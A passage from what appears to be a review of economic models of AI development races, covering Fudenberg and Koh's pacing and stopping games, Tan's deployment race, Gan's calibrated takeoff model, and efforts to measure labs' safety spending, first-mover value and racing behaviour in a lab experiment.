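The last row describes a more competitive market, in which most of what one firm gains comes at the other's expense. Joint growth is still 6%, so firms that see each other's moves immediately still start to prefer pacing at 3%. But a short head start is now worth much more, so an eight-month lag in seeing those moves is enough to end the arrangement.

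Firms could therefore gain from committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They may understate the benefit of this, because they assume that a model poses no risk until its release. If an unreleased model could also cause a disaster, a lag in revealing progress would conceal danger as well as cheating.

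### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, assumes that a firm that stops development can't restart. It also assumes that risk comes only from further development, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped.

Suppose α and β are again 0.10 and 0.04, and the hazard starts at 2% a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year. A firm whose rival has already stopped continues until the hazard equals its own gain from progress, 10%, which happens after about eight years. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too.

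By the time the firms reach this ceiling, they have run a 33% risk of disaster. Both would be better off stopping together after five and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 18%. But a firm that stopped then could not restart, and its rival would continue to year eight and take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume development, the threat of doing so could support an earlier stop. The same threat could also support a race beyond the ceiling.

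The ceiling is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing for ever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In their main example, where the hazard is 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster within a year), this happens only when news takes more than 15 years on average, and equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. When news arrives faster, each firm would like the other to stop first, so both go somewhat past the ceiling. The August revision of *Racing to Ruin* describes this as a war of attrition.

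Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. With the other numbers from the example, faster news first hurts and then helps:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, rational firms can agree to stop together, although racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
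- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

Better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement between firms that distrust each other, unless it is good enough to make one of them willing to go first.

### Does openness raise or lower the danger?

These results seem to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that a race is at least as safe when teams know nothing about capabilities. The main difference is that teams in the 2013 race cannot respond to a rival's choice. In the newer models, firms keep watching each other, so a firm that speeds up must expect its rival to do the same.

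| Model | What the parties learn | Can they respond to each other? | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities | No | Never safer than knowing nothing |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities, in a race that luck may decide | No | Public information can be safer than private |
| Roussel and colleagues | How much capability superintelligence requires | No | Certainty encourages racing |
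| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A rival's internal progress | Yes, at any time | Makes pacing easier at middling hazards |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Yes, by stopping for good | Usually helps, but can hurt if trust is low |

For a company deciding what to disclose, the choice of information matters more than the general case for openness. An evaluator could report whether a firm has kept to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its unreleased models are. Rivals would get the information that deters cheating, but a firm that was behind would learn less about how far it had to catch up. This would work less well if rivals could infer the leader's capability from its pace.

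### Tan's race to deploy

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. Two players wait to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gets the AGI's value V, and if not, both players lose D. In the winner-takes-all case, their expected payoffs are

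leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term cancels when we compare leading with following, so a player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π = 0.6, I = 10 and D = 100. A player then prefers to lead once V exceeds 16.7, but expects a net gain from leading only once V exceeds 83.3. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At V = 50, a player deploys even though it expects to lose 20, because it would expect to lose 40 by following.

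The follower loses 40 only because its rival deploys. If neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better than −20. With these numbers, a player should wait if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will wait too. Tan assumes the rival will race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh give a reason why it might not.

Tan's stronger point is that the threat of future racing deters a firm from breaking away only if that racing could still hurt it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a head start brings somewhat higher profits, and the rival can respond. If the first AGI gave its owner permanent control, the rival would have no means to do so. Tan therefore expects verification to reduce racing while both players are far from AGI, then to intensify it at the end, when a player that is behind sees that its rival is nearly ready. Sharing the prize would reduce that pressure. In the example, guaranteeing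 the follower 44% of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players combined.

A player has a stronger incentive to go first if it believes its AGI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, it expects to gain an extra 0.1 × D from going first. With D = 100, this covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would rather lead than follow even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. A larger D strengthens this preference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* rules out this effect by making the hazard depend only on the leading capability, regardless of who has it.

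### Costs, outsiders and disagreement

Several assumptions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* affect how easily firms can hold back. One is that development has no direct cost, which makes racing look too attractive. If a racing firm instead spends 20% of its profit on development and a pacing firm spends 10%, joint pacing beats joint racing once the hazard exceeds 2.2%, rather than 3%.

The model also has only two firms. If a third firm cost each rival another 4% of profit for every year it raced, joint racing would bring growth of only 2%, and firms would prefer joint pacing at any hazard above 1%. But the upper cutoff would stay at 5%, so restraint would depend on threats over a wider range of hazards, between 1% and 5%, and there would be more firms to watch. One firm determined to race would be enough to defeat that restraint, because it would set the risk for everyone.

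In the model, both firms know the hazard and where the threshold is. If instead one firm thought the hazard was 2% and the other thought it was 6%, the first would expect a payoff of 16.7 if both race and 14.3 if both pace, so it would race. When the firms are level, the second can't lower the risk by holding back, so the less worried firm decides for both, as in the RAND model. Agreement about the danger may therefore be as important as monitoring.

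The assumption that safety progress is free and fixed leaves out the most, because it removes the choice between safety and capability spending that this literature began with. Suppose instead that each firm can spend 20% of its profit on safety research, that each firm's contribution raises the threshold by 0.25 a year, and that the hazard is high enough to keep both firms at the threshold.

| | Rival pays for safety | Rival doesn't pay |
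|---|---|---|
| Firm pays | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Firm doesn't pay | 11.8 | 10.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm does better by leaving the research to the other, but if both do so, the threshold stops rising and neither can develop safely. The firms would still hold capability back, but nobody would be using the time to make AI safer. Repeated responses could solve this problem too, if each firm stopped paying for research whenever the other did. For that to work, each firm would have to see how much its rival actually spends on safety, as well as how fast the rival's capabilities are growing.

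## Putting months and percentages on a race: Gan's calibrated model

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises without using any resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead makes safety research compete with other work for the same chips. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development, with a 75% chance of disaster. If a common rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of disaster. Gan assumed some of these numbers and derived the others from the model.

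### From computing power to risk

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Each lab's computing power, K, doubles every six months. The lab divides it among serving customers, capability research (a share x) and safety research (a share s).

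Capability grows at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK)

A lab's pace rises with the square root of its research computing, so it has to quadruple that computing to double its pace. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period, since better models help with the research that produces their successors. Growth in computing power multiplies the pace by another 2.8, so research at the end is 28 times as fast as at the start. A lab at full speed needs 15 months for the first half of the capability range and three months for the second.

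*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough estimate that such feedback is not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. This doesn't contradict Gan's model, which starts at a later stage, but the tenfold increase remains a guess.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. With 5% of computing power, S grows by 0.086 a month. Half of that growth needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so a lab that raises the share from 5% to 25% learns about 1.6 times as fast. The hazard rate is

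[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

A month of learning at the usual rate therefore removes 8.3% of the hazard at every later level of capability, and a year removes 64%. This assumes that methods developed on weak systems work just as well on much stronger ones.

### When slower development adds risk

The term h(F) is *state risk*, the danger of having a system of a given capability. It builds up for as long as the system exists. The term with k(F) is *step risk*, the danger of advancing to a stronger system, which depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as one of step risk.

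Suppose development takes either 18 or 36 months at a steady pace. With state risk, having the system carries a constant hazard of 2% a month. With the other type of risk, only advances are dangerous, and their total hazard equals 18 months of state risk.

| Source of danger | Safety research | Risk over 18 months | Risk over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the system | None | 30% | 51% |
| Having the system | At Gan's usual rate | 17% | 20% |
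| Advancing it | None | 30% | 30% |
| Advancing it | At Gan's usual rate | 17% | 10% |

If the only danger is constant state risk, slower development adds risk even while safety research continues, because the extra months are safer than the earlier ones but still carry some risk. With step risk, slower development helps only because labs learn more before each advance.

Gan's calibration mixes the two in equal parts and makes both rise steeply with capability, so waiting at an early, fairly harmless level adds little risk and produces knowledge that helps at the dangerous levels later. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither the racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

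Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same distinction to argue that people worried about humanity's survival should often welcome faster technological progress. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so moving through each level twice as fast halves the total hazard, while staying at a dangerous level for ever makes disaster certain.

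The effect of speed on step risk (also called transition risk) depends on ζ, an exponent on speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the risk of crossing a given range by 2^(ζ−1), so the risk falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. In Gan's model of step risk, ζ is 1.

The two models differ mainly in what a slowdown delays. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, protective technologies advance at the same pace as dangerous ones, so slowing everything delays safety too. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows over time however fast capability advances, so slowing capability gives it more time to build up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with an example in which protection improves regardless of the pace of technology. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. Humanity has a 14% chance of surviving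 if A grows as the square root of 1 + t, but disaster is certain if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, which is another reason to reach that wealth sooner, although the argument assumes governments make roughly the right trade-off. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero. That is compatible with wanting AI capability in particular to slow down, provided safety research can progress without stronger AI. If it can't, an early delay reduces risk much less than Gan's constant rate of learning implies. A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes but Gan leaves out.

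### Why the labs race

Each lab in Gan's race chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. The safety share stays at 5%, and customers get the rest. If any lab causes a disaster, every lab loses its whole payoff. Otherwise each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B.

The contest function depends on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), and Gan sets κ at 0.075. A year's lead therefore multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

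Under a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, all the labs keep adding months until the reduction in total hazard from one more month falls to the discount rate, 0.25% a month. The prize doesn't affect this rule, because one of the labs will win it whatever their pace.

A lab acting alone sees less benefit and more cost. If it slows by a month, total hazard falls by only V/3, because its system accounts for a third of the danger. The month costs it 0.25% through discounting and another 2.5% through a smaller chance of the prize. It accepts the delay only if

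V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, which means V ≥ 8.25%

| | Smallest V that justifies a month's delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

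A research share of 0.06% is less like a ban than it looks, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than its entire stock at the start.

The common rule also assumes that no outsider catches up for nearly six years. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by only 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk is 47%. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks China would need about that long to catch up if the United States halted. A country with a determined rival abroad could therefore get less than half of the reduction in risk that the model predicts without this limit.

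More safety research helps less than a slower pace. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk falls to 53.6% if the labs race and to 4.1% under a common rule. The risk would have fallen to about 46% if the racing labs had kept their research share at 50%, but they raise that share to 75%, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. This is another case of risk compensation, and an extreme one, because labs that put 25% into safety and 75% into research have no computing power left for customers. Customer revenue doesn't enter their payoff, so they have no reason in the model to hold any back.

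### Contest or externality?

Racing differs from the common rule because of two forces, the contest for the prize and the externality. The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, which raises the question of how much of that reduction each force explains.

The contest's share of the gap depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39%. The contest's average share is 65%.

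The order matters because the forces multiply each other. The racing threshold of 8.25% is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), where the 3 comes from the externality and the 2.5% from the contest. Removing either one greatly weakens the other's effect. A regulator would learn more from what each measure could achieve alone. Sharing the prize so that finishing first brought no advantage would remove up to 63 points of risk, while making each lab count the losses it imposes on the others would remove up to 42.

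If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger share of the gap.

### More labs, open publication and restraint by one lab

More labs make the race faster if the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk of disaster, while four or five labs put in 95%, the maximum, and run an 81% risk. If each extra lab instead adds its own danger, labs sometimes do less research in response, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rather than Polborn because, as explained earlier, each firm's own system can cause the disaster.

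Open publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all be equally advanced, and none could win the prize by being faster. A lab that sped up would also speed up everyone else, so it would face the full increase in danger. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

This openness differs from the kind in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where teams learn how capable their rivals are but not how to copy them. It is also fragile, because delaying publication restores part of the head start and keeping research private gives labs a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals could also read the findings.

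Restraint by one lab reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what all three labs could achieve together. A promise by all three to stay at 0.06% would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it. Labs in this model choose only once, so they can't use the threats that support restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

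### Where the numbers come from

The main source is *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post from the AI Futures Project. It proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. The post supposes, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap would reduce that chance to around 40%. It describes its writers as "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

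| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| 18 months, 75% risk, three labs | The AI Futures Project's example |
| Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month | Gan's fit to the example's 40% risk |
| 50% of computing power for research, 5% for safety | Gan's assumption |
| Half the hazard is state risk | Gan's assumption |
| Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range | Gan's assumption |
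| The prize is half of the industry's value | Gan's assumption |
| Strength of the contest, κ = 0.075 | Gan's fit, so that labs choose the assumed 50% |
| 69 months and 6% risk under a common rule | Result of the model |

The first row of the results table is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results. Gan chose κ to make the labs race at exactly the pace the example describes, so the model provides no evidence that competition would produce an 18-month takeoff or a 75% risk.

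Gan estimates the effect of the contest as a residual. At the assumed research share, V is 8.25%. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75%, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest's prize. Real labs might put half their computing power into research for other reasons, perhaps because better models attract customers or because their leaders think the risk is far below 75%. The 7.5% would include the effect of these motives too.

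To set the rate of safety learning, Gan treats the capped regime as a 12-month pause in computing growth at the start of takeoff and chooses the rate that reproduces the 40% risk. The total hazard is 1.386 at full speed and 0.511 with the pause (0.018 during the pause and 0.493 after it). This fit credits the whole improvement to a year of early learning, but the AI Futures Project expected much of the benefit to come from other sources, such as safer designs, better monitoring and the withdrawal of misbehaving models. It also argued that extra time is worth most late in takeoff, when smarter AI can help with safety research.

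### Where the fit fails

For some plausible inputs, such as a full-speed risk below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the labs choose a 50% research share. At a risk of 10%, V at that share is only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that discounting and the externality already justify. So the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest.

The survey medians that Jones cites, 5% and 10%, are both below the limit. Gan points out that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than such general estimates suggest, but a reader who still puts its risk at 5% or 10% can't use the fitted contest.

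The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. In a short takeoff, the same total risk falls in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. At a 50% research share, one more month of delay in an 18-month takeoff removes 10.8% of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6% through exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, these figures are 11.0% and 6.4%. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would then do better by either almost stopping or racing as fast as possible. According to Gan, the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model range from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for the shorter takeoffs in that range.

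Other inputs change the race without breaking the model:

| Change | Racing labs' research share | Risk if they race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| κ halved | 8% | 49% | 5.8% |
| κ doubled | 95% | 81% | 5.8% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 12-month takeoff, κ unchanged | 95% | 79% | 7.9% |
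| 36-month takeoff, κ unchanged | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, model refitted | 50% | 25% | 3.8% |

In every row, the common rule is much safer than the race. This supports the claim that if delay gives labs time to learn how to make dangerous systems safer, and that knowledge carries over to stronger systems, competition can waste most of the benefit. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's example can also use the calibration to check whether their views on racing are consistent with it.

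Gan's model doesn't estimate the risk, because none of its important parameters comes from an observed disaster, safety result or race between labs. Gan says the numbers "are not estimates". The rows of the table aren't estimates either, since they change the inputs but keep the equations. They also leave out the most important possibility, that a year of safety research might remove 5% of later hazard, or none, instead of 64%.

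### Three companion papers

Gan has used the same takeoff model to study three other questions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly hazard and delay. In the paper's scenario, the final system's state risk without any safety knowledge is 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months allowed, but if the productivity of safety research is below 57% of its fitted value, no policy can meet both limits.

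A lab can also learn first, which can work. It spends a year entirely on safety while its computing power quadruples, then repeats the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but putting all the spare computing power into safety keeps the risk down to 8% if safety research is 69% as productive as the fitted value.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares customers and capability research as sources of extra computing power for safety. Taking it from research indirectly hurts customers, who wait longer for better services after takeoff. In the baseline, taking it from customers does less harm if they will receive more than about 63.5% of computing power once takeoff ends. A programme that takes computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%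 if the lower starting figure is right.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed by two countries. The lagging country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. It has less to copy as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years a secret effort would need only 5.7 months. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost to both countries only while each has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating, which is no longer the case after month 18.9. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much.

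The direction of this result is plausible and adds to the RAND model, which holds the time needed to detect cheating fixed. The date has much weaker support because it depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumed. The three companion papers don't independently support the racing results. All four papers rely on the same fitted rate of safety learning, so an error in that rate would affect all of them.

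## Which parameters can be measured

Gan assumed or fitted most of the numbers used to calculate the 69 months and the 6%, and the other models rely on similar assumptions and fits. Researchers could measure some of these numbers instead. The table lists the parameters that most affect the models' results.

| Parameter | Where it matters | Existing evidence | Study that could estimate it | Uncertainty that would remain |
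|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources spent on safety | Gan's 5% of computing power | One company's figure for one week, outside counts of staff | Audited logs of computing power with a common definition | Small, once everyone agrees on what counts |
| Value of being first | RAND's A − B, Gan's prize and κ | Revenues, valuations, research costs | Comparison of market shares with months of lead | Moderate for today's products, very large for AGI |
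| Response to a rival's speed | All the race models | Release dates, laboratory games | Study of testing times before and after rivals' releases | Large, because releases are few |
| Effect of safety spending on failures | Jones's ξ, Gan's rate of learning | Tests of particular safeguards | Different safety budgets for copies of one model | Small for failures that testers can produce; for disasters, the effect could still be zero |
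| Chance of disaster | Every model | Surveys and forecasts | None before the event | The models use values from 1% to 75% |

### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures. Safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

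The 5% in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is a share of all computing power, so it isn't directly comparable with that figure. The labs in Gan's model put another 50% into capability research, so safety gets about 9% of their research computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic does the same, safety gets about 3% of its total. Under Gan's formula, a lab at 3% accumulates safety knowledge about 11% more slowly than a lab at 5%, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about what that knowledge achieves.

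Another of Gan's assumptions, that computing power doubles every six months, fits the data well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which is about the same rate.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If 3% of that went to safety, it came to about $300 million in the quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. That amount, for one company's computing power alone, is twelve times the $100 million that DT Next reports as annual spending on AI safety. The $100 million presumably covers something narrower, such as grants.

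Company accounts don't show how much is spent on safety. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but can't separate out the cost of staff, let alone safety staff.

Headcounts have the same weakness. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how AI companies divide their staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the result as about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The count does not define "safety", and it adds an xAI team of two or three to about 200 people at OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

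Job advertisements are public and easy to count, but they don't measure safety spending. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Vacancies show whom a company hopes to hire next, and these figures don't separate safety research from other research.

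### Deciding what counts as safety

The share of computing power a company spends on safety depends heavily on whether monitoring counts as safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. Suppose a company spends 3% of its computing power on safety research, then adds monitoring that uses 20% as much computing power as everything it already runs. Its safety share rises to 19% (23 out of 120) if monitoring counts as safety, but falls to 2.5% (3 out of 120) if monitoring counts as an ordinary part of running agents.

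The right definition of safety spending depends on the model. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that protects every later system, so monitoring today's agents shouldn't count unless it also teaches the company something lasting. In Jones's model, any spending that lowers the risk counts, including monitoring. A single published "safety share" therefore can't be used for both models, and companies would do better to publish each category of spending separately.

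Published research is a poor substitute for company data. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic. A commenter then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site that the count had missed. Another explained that companies seldom publish work that improves their best models, so the count of total research is incomplete too. Finke calls the result an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to the thing of interest, which seems fair.

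The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, partly for transparency, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are useful for comparing what companies do and disclose, but they don't measure how much any of it lowers the risk.

Better data would require access to company records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours of every job it runs and that auditors check the logs. They think companies could cheat a basic version too easily, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. In their example, capability research takes 66% of computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. An error of six percentage points would be small compared with that difference, but it would be twice the safety share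 estimated above for Anthropic. Such audits therefore look better suited to enforcing a limit on capability research than to measuring safety effort.

### What being first is worth

The race models need the difference in reward between coming first and coming second, but market data more often show the difference between the leaders and everyone else. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, for example, points to a large reward for being near the front, at least among start-ups. But the 89% is the two companies' combined share, so it doesn't show what either would lose by slipping from first to second.

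Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is closer to the comparison needed for the models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company's models had gone through a rough patch relative to its rivals'. Its revenue still grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Prediction markets on the company's value fell only about 4% on the news, though traders already knew about the rough patch. A company can evidently fall behind for a few months without losing its business. But revenue can grow while market share shrinks, and this growth was slower than before, so the quarter doesn't show that falling behind costs a company little.

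An economist could do better by comparing market shares with leads over many months. In Gan's contest function, where κ (the effect of a month's lead) is 0.075, a six-month lead gives a lab 61% of the prize on average in a two-firm race. Suppose developers six months ahead of one rival typically took 55% of their joint revenue. κ would then be

ln(55/45) / 6 = 0.033

which is less than half of Gan's 0.075. The change would matter, because halving that number cuts the racing labs' risk from 75% to 49% in Gan's model. The economist would have to allow for price cuts, existing contracts and the effect of revenue on research, since a company that sells more can also afford to build better models.

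How fast rivals can catch up also affects the value of a lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went on finding out what works. A rival that learns this can skip some of the search and reach the same result for a fraction of the cost, though it would still spend more than a tenth as much because it would need some experiments of its own. In the RAND model, cheaper catch-up would raise B, the payoff from arriving second, and so weaken the reason to accelerate.

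All of these data concern products that people can buy today. If the first AGI gave its owner lasting control over rivals, as in Tan's bleakest case, past market shares would be almost useless for estimating the prize.

### How developers respond to a rival's release

Researchers could measure this response with an *event study*, which compares what happens just after a certain kind of event with what happens at other times. The event would be a rival's major release, and the outcome would be how long a developer tests its next model between the end of training and launch. If competition cuts into safety, testing times should be shorter after a rival's release.

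There are too few major releases to measure quickly how much a rival's launch shortens testing. Suppose testing times average 60 days, with a standard deviation of 30 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-day cut, researchers would need about 140 releases that followed a rival's launch and 140 that didn't. For a 20-day cut, they would need about 35 of each. With 25 major releases a year across the industry, collecting enough data would take nearly three years for the larger cut and eleven for the smaller one, by which time the technology would have changed substantially.

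Release dates are public, but the date training ended usually isn't, so companies would have to supply it. Researchers would also have to rule out common causes. New chips can speed up every developer at once, and a company that expects a rival's launch may hurry before it happens.

Pauses also provide evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. Here a rival did not follow, contrary to the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The evidence is weak because Anthropic may have thought that OpenAI's reason for pausing didn't apply to its own systems.

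### People in a race game

Laboratory games avoid the shortage of releases because researchers can run as many races as they can pay for. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 341 people through Prolific, an online platform, for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Safe also earned 1 point if the rival chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe, while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 points in the same cases. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

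Choosing Unsafe could hurt players only at the end, when a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 30% chance of a setback. The maximum was 10% for 98 participants, 60% for 105 and 90% for 138.

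Domingos and Han expected participants to play more safely at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their play. Neither prediction held. After seeing early results, they added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two groups. So participants did react to the size of the risk, but only when the difference was large.

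The theory clearly fails to predict the lack of difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In an evolutionary model of the game, where higher-earning strategies spread through a population, the predicted share of Unsafe choices drops from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. Domingos and Han could match the human data only by giving payoffs very little influence on which strategies spread.

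Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe in the round after a rival did. The odds rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, depending on what else the analysis took into account, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65–70% of the time. But the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, gives a factor of only about 1.3 after a participant's own Safe choice, and that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

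The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes first-round choices. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

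The rules may also produce part of the effect. A player who finishes behind can't suffer a setback, and Unsafe earns 1.4 points more in every round whatever the rival does. Someone who expects to lose therefore does better by choosing Unsafe, whether or not they fear falling behind. Weak teams in the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues skimp on safety for a similar reason.

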